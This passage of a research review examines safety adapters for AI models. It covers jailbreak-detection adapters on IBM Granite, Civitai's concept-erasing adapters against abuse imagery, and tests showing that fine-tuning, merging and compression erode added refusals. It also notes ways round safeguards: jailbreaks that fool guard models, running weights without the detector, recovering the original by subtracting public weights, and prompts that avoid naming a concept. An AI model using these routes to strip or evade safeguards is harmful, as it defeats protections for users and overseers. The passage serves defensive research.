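Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, then built the method into vLLM, a widely used program for running models. They measured speedups of up to 58 times for a 16-token output and more than 100 times for the first token. The first-token figure is more relevant to a detector that replies with one letter. Both studies compare activated LoRA with ordinary LoRA. A separate guard model also has to read the whole conversation, but a small one could do so quickly, so activated LoRA's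 advantage over it may be much smaller.

The detector can reuse the cache only if the unmodified base model produced it. A fine-tuned derivative computes different keys and values, so a detector made for the base can still check the derivative's conversations but has to read them from the start. If the derivative is a LoRA file, the software can switch that file off and run the detector on the original weights. This avoids the main difficulty for reusable refusal modules, because the detector doesn't have to fit the derivative. If someone has merged the derivative into a full model, its owner must either keep a separate copy of the base or run the detector on altered weights, where its accuracy is uncertain.

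### How accurate the detectors are

An activated adapter can change how the model interprets a conversation after reading it, but not how the model reads it. Greenewald and colleagues found that an activated adapter sometimes needs a higher rank than an ordinary LoRA to perform as well. They trained two rank-32 detectors, one activated and one ordinary, to recognise jailbreaks that use social manipulation, then tested both on 3,282 prompts from datasets they hadn't used in training.

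| Detector | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated LoRA | 92.5% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 94.3% | 89.8% | 1.1% |

*Jailbreak detectors for Granite 3.2 8B Instruct.*

The activated detector is faster, but it missed 13.7% of the jailbreaks, about a third more than the ordinary detector, which missed 10.2%. Greenewald and colleagues see very little difference between the two.

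False alarms may matter more to a company. Judging by the accuracy figures, about half the test prompts were jailbreaks, a far higher share than most products would receive. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the activated detector would catch 86 of them and flag about 1,300 harmless prompts, so 94% of its flags would be wrong. That might be acceptable if a flag triggered a slower second check, but not if it blocked a paying customer. The detector could also do worse on innocent questions that sound dangerous, because the harmless test prompts came from Dolly, a general set of instructions.

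Attackers can target the detector as well as the chat model. Lv, Zhao and colleagues confirmed on three public benchmarks that jailbreaks can mislead guard models, and their paper *Gamma-Guard* proposes small adapters to make the guards more robust. A detection adapter runs on the same weights as the chat model it protects, so a prompt that works against one might also work against the other.

### IBM's Granite Libraries

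IBM has gone furthest in offering detection as one of many useful functions. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* introduces the Granite Libraries, three sets of adapters released in 2026 for the company's Granite models. Many of the adapters support retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using documents found by a search.

| Library | What its adapters do |
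|---|---|
| RAG | Rewrite or clarify a query, judge whether the documents can answer it, detect unsupported claims, add citations |
| Core | Check an answer against requirements, trace its sources, estimate its certainty |
| Guardian | Detect harmful content, detect factual errors, correct factual errors, check compliance with a policy |

*The 12 adapters in the Granite Libraries.*

Much of the Guardian library deals with a product's reliability rather than dangerous content. According to IBM's *Granite Guardian Library*, the policy adapter takes any written policy and a scenario, then decides whether the scenario complies with the policy, violates it or is ambiguous. A shop could use it to enforce its refund rules. An earlier IBM collection, *rag-intrinsics-lib*, has ten functions for retrieval and checking answers but none for detecting harm. IBM has since added harm detection to a toolkit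 that developers have several other reasons to install.

IBM Research's main accuracy example also comes from outside safety. When prompted to check whether an answer met a set of requirements, Granite 4.1 3B had a balanced accuracy of 51%, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question. With the requirement adapter, it reached 84%. This is good evidence that a trained adapter can work better than a prompt, but it doesn't show how well the Guardian adapters detect harm.

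Developers can also combine the libraries with IBM's *Granite Switch*, a tool that builds a base model and chosen adapters into a single model with one command. A developer who wants citations can include the harm detector with almost no extra effort, and anyone who copies the finished model gets the detector too. However, every adapter stays off until software calls it by name. antonpuz's *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview* reproduces IBM's example, in which the adapter checks a request for help with hacking a friend's email and returns a score. The developer's own code treats a score of 0.5 or more as a risk. According to the same model card, the Guardian adapters don't replace safety testing of the whole application.

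IBM's developer tools encourage developers to use these adapters. *Guardian Documentation Migration* (planetf1, 2026) proposed changing the instructions for Mellea, IBM's programming library, to cover the four adapter functions instead of an outdated Guardian interface. A developer who follows the new instructions would use the adapters without having to look for them.

However, the adapters work only with Granite models. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still promotes a separate guard, Granite Guardian 4.1, for screening the prompts and responses of any AI model. A company that uses another developer's closed model can run that guard but can't load a Guardian adapter, so demand for detection doesn't always mean demand for detection adapters.

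### Correcting a harmful answer

Blocking a harmful answer leaves the customer without a usable reply. IBM's harm-correction adapter for Granite Guardian 3.2, a guard model with 5 billion weights, is meant to supply one. In IBM's example code, the guard first classifies the chat model's answer and reports a confidence level. The software then loads the adapter onto the guard, which rewrites the unsafe answer. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B Factuality Correction LoRA* does the same for factual errors, using a reliable text as its reference.

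A company may well prefer a corrected answer to a refusal. But these adapters attach to the guard model rather than the chat model, so the company still has to run both.

### Guards from other developers

NVIDIA has also used LoRA to make guards. In *AEGIS* (2024), its researchers trained rank-16 adapters for Llama Guard on 11,000 examples. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists two resulting guards, Defensive and Permissive. *ReasoningShield* (2025) explains that the defensive version counts messages with the intermediate label "Needs Caution" as harmful, while the permissive one counts them as harmless. A company can therefore choose whether to risk more false alarms or more missed harmful messages, and can switch by loading the other adapter.

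NVIDIA's adapters run on Llama Guard, so the installer still needs memory for a second model. The other major guards in *ExpGuard*'s overview are complete models, including Meta's later versions of Llama Guard and the ShieldGemma family, whose largest model has 27 billion weights. Among these products, only IBM's Guardian library attaches the detector to the chat model itself.

### Detecting is not refusing

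A model with restored refusals refuses harmful requests wherever someone runs it, but a detector protects people only if software acts on its result. IBM's instructions for the early Granite 3.0 adapter include one sample program that answers the user only if the safety check returns N, and another that prints the result and then answers regardless. Both are demonstrations, but a developer who copied the second would get no protection from the detector.

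The detector also leaves the chat model as capable of giving harmful answers as before. Anyone who has the weights can run them without the detector, and a person seeking harmful answers has good reason to. Even a Granite Switch model with the detector built in behaves like the base model when no software calls the adapter.

A company that answers for its product has a reason to make that call, since its chatbot could embarrass it or harm a customer. A hobbyist running a model at home has much less reason, because the detector would mostly screen the hobbyist's own requests. There are exceptions, such as k33g (2026), who added a small Granite Guardian to a tool for running models locally in *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me* and used it to check both prompts and responses. But k33g was writing for developers and chose a separate guard model, so the example is weak evidence that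 ordinary users would install a detection adapter.

Developers also have to set up detection again for every product. If someone merges a refusal module into a popular model, people who download the merged model get the safeguard without doing anything. But if a bank adds a detector to its chatbot, its customers benefit, while another company using the same model has to write its own code to run the detector and respond to the result.

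## Safeguards applied by the host, and Civitai's concept-erasing adapters

A host could protect far more people with one decision than a company that screens only its own product. Civitai stores image models and adapters made by other people and runs many of them on its own servers, so visitors can generate pictures from prompts without downloading anything. If the site loads a safety adapter whenever it runs a model, the safeguard covers every picture made there, including those requested by people who would never have installed it. Widespread use would then depend on persuading a few hosts instead of millions of users.

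Civitai tried this from 2024 onwards with concept-erasing adapters, using a design that academic and industry researchers had published a few months earlier.

### An adapter that removes one concept

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. They call it a semi-permeable membrane, or SPM, because it is meant to block one concept and let everything else through.

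It works on diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image, taking the prompt into account. An SPM alters that prediction by adding a term to the output y that each adapted matrix W computes from its input x:

y = Wx + (v_regᵀx)v_sig

The vector v_sig is a fixed direction away from the unwanted concept. The scalar v_regᵀx sets how far the adapter moves the output in that direction, and it is zero when the input x is orthogonal to v_reg. This is a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the file is 1.7 megabytes, about 1/2,000 of the model's size.

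Training uses two losses. The erasing loss needs a surrogate, a concept for the model to draw instead of the target. If ε(c) is the original network's noise prediction for concept c, the adapted network should predict the following for the target:

ε(surrogate) − η[ε(target) − ε(surrogate)]

The loss is the squared distance from that value. Suppose one entry of the prediction is 5 for Snoopy and 3 for the surrogate. With η = 1, the adapter learns to produce 3 − (5 − 3) = 1, which is past the surrogate's value and further from Snoopy's. A larger η erases more thoroughly. The surrogate can also be a specific replacement, and one of the adapters the researchers released turns Luke Skywalker into Darth Vader.

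On its own, this loss would damage other concepts too. The anchoring loss therefore penalises any change in the network's predictions for concepts other than the target. Training samples those concepts with a probability proportional to

(1 − |cosine similarity to the target|)^α

With α = 1, a concept with a similarity of 0.2 comes up four times as often as one with a similarity of 0.8, and with α = 2, sixteen times as often. This keeps distant concepts fixed while letting near-synonyms of the target change with it. Neither loss needs pictures or captions, because both compare the adapted network with the original.

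### Setting the strength from the prompt

Several SPMs loaded together can still alter images unrelated to their target concepts. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply each SPM's effect by a number γ, computed from the prompt. γ is the larger of two scores. One is the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space. The other is the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt.

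In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a swirling night sky above a village "in the style of Van Gogh". The prompt's CLIP similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, but the full name appears, so γ is 1 and the adapter works at full strength. A prompt for a Picasso would barely activate it.

This rule needs no training, unlike the gate in *CLEAR*, the prompt-sensitive refusal adapter. But a prompt that describes a concept without naming it gets only the similarity score, so the adapter is weakest against someone who deliberately avoids the obvious words.

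### Erasure, preservation and transfer

Lyu and colleagues compared SPM with three earlier methods that fine-tune the image model itself. After erasing Snoopy, they generated 800 pictures for each concept they tested. They used a CLIP classifier to label each Snoopy picture as closer to Snoopy or to the surrogate. For other concepts, they compared pictures from before and after the erasure using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ.

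| Method | Snoopy pictures classed as the surrogate | Change to Mickey Mouse (FID) | Change to dogs (FID) | FID from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% | – | – | 13.24 |
| ESD | 77.6% | 129.1 | 45.9 | 13.68 |
| Concept Ablation | 5.5% | 110.9 | 96.4 | 15.42 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.3% | 53.6 | 75.7 | 16.84 |
| SPM | 20.1% | 28.4 | 10.1 | 13.24 |

*Erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A higher figure in the first column means more thorough erasure, and lower FIDs are better.*

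SPM preserved other concepts far better than the other methods did, and it left the quality of ordinary pictures unchanged. It still preserved other concepts best when the researchers erased Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob together. In that test, the change to pictures of dogs was 14.7 with SPM, compared with 50.8 for ESD and 183.3 for Selective Amnesia.

SPM's erasure was weaker than ESD's. The classifier still labeled about 80% of SPM's pictures "Snoopy", compared with 22% of ESD's. Lyu and colleagues consider SPM's erasure sufficient, judging by sample pictures, and a classifier with only two options may choose Snoopy for any cartoon that vaguely resembles him. A host that wanted to keep a trademarked character off its site might accept weaker erasure, but for illegal images, erasure should probably take priority over preservation.

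The nudity test is closer to what a host needs. Lyu and colleagues trained one SPM on the single word "nudity" and ran 4,703 risky prompts, many of which never mention it. A detector found 85.3% fewer exposed body parts in the resulting pictures than in the original model's. Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, reduced the count by less than 30%. The SPM still left about one in seven exposed body parts, so a host relying on it would need another check.

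Transfer between models matters most to a host with thousands of them. The researchers trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and loaded them, without retraining, onto version 1.5 and three of the most downloaded community models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper. In the sample pictures, the target concept disappears from each model's output while other subjects stay much the same. All of these models belong to the Stable Diffusion 1 family, so the result resembles the one for SafeGene, whose refusal module worked on several derivatives of one base model.

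Transfer also saves training time when the same concept has to be erased from several models. One SPM takes 1.2 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor, however many models use it. ESD takes 0.7 hours for each concept on each model. Erasing 20 concepts from five models would take 24 hours of training with SPM and 70 with ESD. For a thousand models, SPM would still take 24 hours, while ESD would take 14,000.

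But each SPM adds 0.15 seconds to every picture. With 20 loaded, a picture that took three seconds takes six, which would roughly double a busy host's computing bill.

### Civitai loads adapters into its generator

Civitai already had a reason to act, because OctoML, which supplied computing power for the site's image generator, had ended their relationship after an investigation by 404 Media, according to the outlet's article *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The investigation found users generating images that, according to internal OctoML material, "could be categorized as child pornography".

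In April 2024, Civitai announced that it had developed SPMs that could remove the concept of children from existing image models. Some widely used open models could combine adult sexual content with depictions of children because their training data contained both. Removing the concept of children prevents this without anyone having to train an adapter on abuse imagery. The drawback is that the model can no longer draw innocent pictures of children. This mattered less to Civitai than it would to most image services, because its rules already banned photorealistic depictions of children.

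The company then published a guide to its method, with settings for training SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on its larger successor SDXL and on Pony Diffusion. The guide recommends a graphics card with 20 gigabytes of memory for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 48 for SDXL. Civitai also put the guide on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

For its own generator, Civitai trained separate SPMs on different concepts and merged them into one, as people do with ordinary LoRA files. Merging should avoid the extra time that each adapter adds, but it probably also disables the prompt rule, because a merged file no longer has a separate strength for each concept. According to the guide, loading an SPM as an ordinary LoRA turns the prompt rule off, and the adapter then has more effect on concepts it wasn't meant to touch. If the merged adapter works the same way, it slightly alters every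 picture the generator makes, whatever the prompt.

Civitai also had a lighter safeguard called Safe Helper. It is an embedding, a small learned piece of text that the software adds to the prompt or to the negative prompt (the list of what the picture should avoid). *审核用的-成年化..提示词*, a copy of Civitai's description on a Chinese model-sharing site, says the generator added the embedding whenever it detected a mature theme or keyword, which pushed the model away from drawing children as far as the technology allowed.

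Unlike the merged adapter, which may have affected innocent prompts, Safe Helper left them alone, but it depended on the detector to recognise mature prompts. Users could also see its effects. *InjectableResource*, a collection of three embeddings that Civitai inserted into prompts, carries a warning that they affect reproducibility. Someone who copied a prompt and its settings from the site and ran them at home could get a different picture.

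### What the adapters didn't cover

Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, gives the most detailed outside account of how far the adapters reached. Civitai joined Thorn's Safety by Design commitments in April 2024 and agreed to report every three months. Thorn relies on each company's own answers and doesn't audit them, but it lists what each company has yet to do.

Portnoff (2024), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, found that the central gap was that Civitai used SPMs only in its own generator and required nothing similar for models downloaded from the site. Portnoff concluded that Civitai would have to extend the safeguard to those downloads, where necessary, to meet its commitment. This was most pressing for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives, because researchers had confirmed that version 1.5 could produce child sexual abuse imagery.

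Civitai had one way to stop users from removing the adapter. It restricted certain models to its generator, so users could make pictures with them but couldn't download the weights. This works only while the host has the only copy, and a model's creator can upload the same file elsewhere. It also removes much of the reason for sharing open models, since people can no longer run or modify them on their own computers.

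Progress on downloads was slow. In early 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) recorded that Civitai had applied its approach to one series of models and was testing it for the rest of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. The annual report later that year, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), describes the same position.

The figures for individual models also suggest that Civitai found it easier to delete a file than to repair it.

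| Reporting period | Models removed because they could produce abuse imagery | Repaired and uploaded again |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2024 | about 5 to 10 a month | 1 |
| Up to January 2025 | 198 | 15 |
| Up to April 2025 | 282 | 15 |

*Civitai's answers to Thorn. The totals in the last two rows run from April 2024.*

The estimate for autumn 2024 comes from Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024). Between the last two reports, Civitai removed another 84 models and put none back with a safeguard. Overall it repaired about one in twenty. Portnoff and Simpson don't say why it repaired so few, but a repair takes work and testing, and the person who uploaded a problematic model may not want it back in a safer form.

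Civitai also had trouble finding these models. It relied mainly on reports from users, because it had no automatic way to test new uploads and lacked the hardware to test every file. It left much of the checking to contributors. The volunteer who made the *AIGen Safeguard Tool* quotes Civitai's request that people make sure, before uploading a model, that it doesn't tend to produce photorealistic images of minors, and asks how anyone can test that without risking creating illegal pictures. The tool instead lets contributors block chosen kinds of prompt in the models they share.

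### Building the safeguard into the download

A host could also offer downloaders a model that already contains the safeguard. A research group that publishes as Visualignment has made three such models. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method the group used, which covers 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content. That is far more than an SPM covers. Earlier methods lost quality once they erased more than about 100 concepts.

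Liu and colleagues first had a language model list harmful concepts and write a prompt for each. The language model then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part, changing as little else as possible. The image model generated a picture from both versions, producing pairs of similar images, one meant to be safe and one unsafe. The process uses no human labellers.

They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers also use to teach language models which of two answers people prefer. For each picture, it measures how much better the model being trained predicts the noise than a frozen copy of the original does. If that gain is g_safe for the safe picture and g_unsafe for the unsafe one, the loss is

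L = −log σ(β(g_safe − g_unsafe))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Before training, both gains are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and the gains reach 1 and −1, the loss falls to 0.13. The model learns to reproduce the safe picture more accurately and the unsafe one less accurately.

Liu and colleagues apply this loss twice to each pair. With the harmful prompt, it trains the model to draw the safe picture anyway. With the safe prompt, it trains the model to keep drawing what the user asked for when the request is innocent. An SPM responds to a concept, whereas this training can take account of context. For example, a knife is harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment.

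A single adapter trained on all the concepts performed worse as the list grew, so the researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for each category and merged them with a procedure called Co-Merge. They ran a sample of harmful prompts through each adapter and recorded how strongly every neuron responded. For each position in the merged adapter, they copied the neuron from the adapter whose neuron at that position had the strongest response on the most prompts. If the violence adapter's neuron responded most strongly to six prompts out of ten and the sexual-content adapter's to the other four, the merged adapter would get the violence adapter's neuron.

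Copying keeps the adapters from interfering with each other, as they can when people add LoRA files together. It also discards the losing neurons completely, so it depends on the categories using mostly different parts of the network. Liu and colleagues assume they do, reasoning that blood and naked skin should involve different weights. They report that the finished method beats earlier ones on many benchmarks.

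The group released the results as complete models. Visualignment lists safe versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL on Hugging Face, all last updated in January or February 2025. In the instructions for Visualignment's *safe SDXL*, a single line of code loads the whole model, so the user has no separate adapter to leave out.

Merging the safety adapter into Stable Diffusion's weights is easy to reverse because the original weights are public. Anyone can subtract them from the safe version to recover the adapter, or just use the original model. Liu and colleagues argue that merging makes the safeguard difficult to reverse, which would be true if the original weights were secret. The merged release protects people who want a safer model, or who receive one by default, from producing harmful pictures by accident.

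It also does nothing for existing derivatives. A person who likes the style of Realistic Vision won't get that style from a safe copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A host could try extracting the safety update by subtraction and adding it to each derivative, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues did with refusals in RESTA. For now, hosts don't seem to be offering even the safe models. According to the Hugging Face page for safe SDXL, none of the companies that run models through the site had deployed it.

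### Civitai's move to scanning

Civitai meanwhile put more of its effort into checking finished pictures. In 2024, Portnoff noted that Civitai did not automatically scan what its generator produced. By early 2025, it was scanning every picture for signs of minors and for sexual or mature content, then sending flagged ones to human reviewers.

Those checks showed that the other safeguards let some material through. Up to January 2025, Civitai had blocked 252,511 prompts, about 0.027% of all requests, and had found 178 AI-generated abuse images among the generator's outputs. The percentage implies roughly 900 million requests, so known failures were extremely rare. The true number of failures is uncertain because Civitai had not been scanning for the whole period and said its detectors were only 75% to 80% accurate. That accuracy figure can't apply to ordinary images, because a detector that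 was wrong about a fifth of them would have sent reviewers many millions of harmless ones.

The figures also don't show how much the adapters contributed, because prompt filters, warnings and account bans were in use at the same time. Civitai hasn't published a comparison of its generator with and without SPMs.

Each new model family also needs a new set of SPMs, because an SPM depends on the internal structure of the model it was trained for. A scanner checks only the finished picture, so the same one can be used with any model. In January 2025, Civitai told users in *Calling All LLM Enthusiasts!* (2025) that the site's protections had worked well with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony, but that image generation was moving on and there was room for a better solution.

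According to Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (November 2025), at the start of 2025 the site was using its SPMs, a prompt filter from OpenAI, and text-matching rules for 18,000 concepts and their variations. The article says of this system, "It worked. Mostly." It attributes the remaining trouble to the slow pace of changes, because a developer had to write, review and release a fix for each new problem, which took days.

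That verdict covers the whole system, so it doesn't show that the adapters in particular failed. The complaint about engineering work applies at least as well to the text rules. Still, an SPM is also slow to change because of the engineering work involved. Training one takes little more than an hour, but the host then has to merge it with the others and test the result on many models, and a mistake affects every picture the generator makes.

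In March 2025, Civitai began scanning generated pictures with a vision-language model, which can read both images and text. It worked with Moonbounce, whose software lets staff write a rule, test it on hundreds of images and revise it within minutes. When payment processors required Civitai to ban several more categories of content in April, it had rules for them running within hours. In May it added a game in which users rate pictures. Users submit millions of ratings each month, which help staff find mistakes in the rules.

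The article lists the safeguards in use by November: text scanning, image classification, checks for real people's likenesses, Thorn's detection of child abuse imagery and the community ratings. The list doesn't include SPMs. Civitai may still have been running them in the background, but it no longer highlighted them as a safeguard.

Scanning has drawbacks that an adapter avoids. The generator must make a harmful picture before the scanner can block it, and the host pays for a check on every image. Civitai told Thorn in early 2025 that moderation tools took up about a quarter of its development time. But a scanner also checks pictures that people made elsewhere and uploaded, and staff can review what it flags and report it to the authorities. An adapter leaves no record of what it prevented, so a host can't easily tell whether it is working.

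The change also moved Civitai further from a safeguard that people could share. Anyone can download an SPM and load it on their own computer, even if few would choose to. The scanning system stays on the company's servers, so it has no effect on a picture that someone makes with a downloaded model and never uploads.

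## Whether a safety module survives further training, merging and a new base model

A safeguard that a company runs on its own servers lasts as long as the company keeps running it, but one inside a published model passes to people who train the model further, merge it with others, compress it to fit a laptop and eventually replace it with a newer release. Hosts and companies that use detection adapters can reapply their safeguard to whatever model they run. Repaired adapters and refusal modules protect later users only if each person in the chain passes the safeguard on intact.

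Whether a safeguard survives also depends on whether it is merged into the model's weights or kept as a separate file. A merged safeguard always loads with the model, but every later change to the weights affects it. A separate file's parameters stay the same when the model's weights change, but anyone can leave the file out, and the model may change until the file no longer works well with it. Capability adapters also break under these conditions, so the losses in safety adapters should be compared with theirs.

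### Further training

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers strengthened the refusals of two instruction-tuned models, training one version of each on 256 safety examples and another on about 10,000. All four resulting models had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The researchers then trained them on harmless Alpaca examples, as someone customising the model might. The added refusals were in the models' own weights, as those from a merged safety adapter would be.

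| Model and added safeguard | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 examples | 0.0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 examples | 0.0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 examples | 0.0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
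| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 examples | 0.0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

*ASR before and after harmless training, averaged over two random seeds, with GPT-4o mini as judge.*

A perfect score at release was a poor predictor of whether a safeguard would last. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, both models with the small safeguard answered more harmful requests than the same models with no added safeguard. The large safeguard helped Llama but not Qwen. LoRA training did far less damage than full fine-tuning, but the protection still wore off as the training data grew. The smaller damage from LoRA is good news for hosts where most derivatives are LoRA files.

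Guo and colleagues also measured how training affected skills. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples cut the original Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss that a developer could notice. The damage from LoRA training was harder to notice. The Llama model with the large safeguard scored 63.1% on the knowledge test before training on the 5,000 examples and 63.2% afterwards, while its ASR rose from zero to 31.2%.

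For a fairer comparison, they gave the models a new skill and then applied the same 100-example full fine-tuning. Training on news articles raised Qwen's score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4, and the later fine-tuning lowered it to 37.9, leaving about four-fifths of the gain. The same fine-tuning had removed all of Qwen's added refusals and most of the refusals it had started with. The other three skill tests are less useful because the first round of training either barely raised the scores or lowered them.

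Their explanation is that harmless training leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but disrupts the last steps that turn it into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its next word directly from those activations, so the copy would have worked wherever the damage lay. Two other results are more persuasive. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut the ASR of the Llama model with the large safeguard from 59.6% to 2.1%. Training on 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training. Repair therefore takes few examples, but someone has to know the model needs it.

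Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, trained a safety adapter, a LoRA file trained on safety data, and then trained the same file further on language understanding, maths or code. After the further training, the ordinary LoRA file refused harmful requests far less often, especially when it had been trained on the roughly 170,000 language examples. Their variant, LoRI, preserved the refusals much better. It fixes the matrix A at random values and, in its sparse version, lets each task change only a tenth of the entries in B. The sets of entries for different tasks overlap by about 1%, so later training leaves most of the safety entries unchanged. But whoever does the later training has to use LoRI too, and someone unaware of the safeguard has little reason to.

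For image models, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, fine-tuned eleven safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on harmless pictures. One used SPM, the concept-erasing adapter that Civitai adopted. They report frequent breakdowns, but their scoring formula suggests something milder:

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Here Δ is the change in the percentage of harmful pictures, so a robustness score R of 0.5 means no change. SPM scored 0.684 after training on general photographs, which implies that the percentage fell by about 0.8 points. Its worst language result, 0.209 after training on Hindi captions, implies a rise of 1.3 points from 8%. The lowest score for any safeguard on any of the three sets of harmful prompts was 0.011, which implies a rise of only 4.5 points. Either the losses were small or the printed formula omits a scaling factor. Image quality improved for all eleven after the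 general training, so a developer who checked only image quality would have seen nothing wrong.

### Merging models and loading several adapters

People often combine models by adding or averaging their weights. Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that one misaligned model can compromise the safety of the merged model, as Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) recount in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*.

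Newer results show that the effect of merging on safety depends on both the parent and the base. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges from three instruction-tuned models, using four merging methods and five strengths. Each merge added either a harmless maths adapter or the changes from a refusal-removed model. They tested the merges with 400 harmful requests and counted a success only when two judges agreed.

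The maths merges didn't weaken the safety of the two models with strong refusals. ASR fell from 20% to as little as 9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to 7% on Llama-3.1-8B, although Ma and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to how the judges scored copyright requests. Merging in the refusal-removed model raised ASR to as much as 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama. Those peaks are unsurprising, since adding all of that model's changes to the base recreates it, but ASR also rose steadily at lower strengths. Mistral-7B started at 48%, and both kinds of merge raised its ASR. The choice of merging method hardly mattered.

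A safety adapter can also weaken when combined with ordinary adapters. Zhang and colleagues trained four LoRA adapters separately and merged them. The simplest method adds the four updates together, each at 40% strength, which is equivalent to loading all four adapters at once at that strength. TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts where adapters change a weight in opposite directions, while DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

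| Model and method | Language | Maths | Code | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, each adapter alone | 87.1% | 64.4% | 34.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, added | 85.0% | 57.8% | 13.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, TIES | 72.6% | 24.0% | 32.5% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, DARE | 79.1% | 48.9% | 34.1% | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B, each adapter alone | 86.9% | 57.8% | 33.8% | 91.9% |
| Mistral-7B, added | 82.5% | 52.4% | 32.3% | 75.6% |
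| Mistral-7B, TIES | 31.3% | 23.5% | 32.0% | 81.9% |
| Mistral-7B, DARE | 76.1% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 83.4% |

*Scores of four LoRA adapters before and after merging. The last column is the refusal rate on HEx-PHI.*

Refusals fell in every merge, but so did nearly all the other scores. Simple addition damaged code most on Llama and refusals most on Mistral, and TIES ruined maths on both, so the safeguard was not especially fragile here. The scores for each adapter alone make this comparison possible. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) criticises merging studies that leave such scores out, because readers then can't tell whether merging did the damage or the adapter was poor to begin with.

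Some merging tools add the A matrices together and the B matrices together before multiplying them, which creates unwanted products such as the safety adapter's B times the maths adapter's A. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) notes that the same update BA can also come from many different pairs of B and A. The choice of pair makes no difference while an adapter runs alone, but it can alter the result once adapters interact. Two safety adapters with identical effects on their own could therefore behave differently in the same merge.

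Even two safeguards can interfere with each other when merged. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the small model Gemma-3-1B to rate the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, compared with 88% for the refusal model alone, but accuracy at rating harm fell from 77% to 13% at best. Random guessing would score 25%, so the merged models probably often refused or replied in words when they should have given a rating.

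The two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles, so they didn't directly oppose each other. The refusal changes were four to five times as large, partly because that model had trained on 262,000 examples and the other on 9,000. When the researchers cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, three of the four methods still lost the ratings. DARE-TIES, which combines the two methods in the table, recovered to 20% accuracy, but its refusal rate dropped to 29%. A detection adapter is therefore safer as a separate file that software switches on when needed, as IBM's design allows.

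Safety and skill differ more clearly when an instruction-tuned model is merged back towards its pre-trained version. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the share of pre-trained weights grew, for both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Knowledge of hazardous subjects stayed almost flat, between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because the pre-trained model is already public. That may be true for someone seeking a dangerous model, but not for someone who downloads the merge expecting a chat model's refusals.

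### Compression to fewer bits

Most people who run models at home use compressed copies, which store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so the compression program rounds every weight to one of them. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it still writes well.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether checking the quality of ordinary answers is enough to approve a compressed model. It covered 51 combinations of six models and various storage formats. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B compressed with a method called GPTQ, answers became 8.5 points closer to the reference texts while the refusal rate fell by 68 points.

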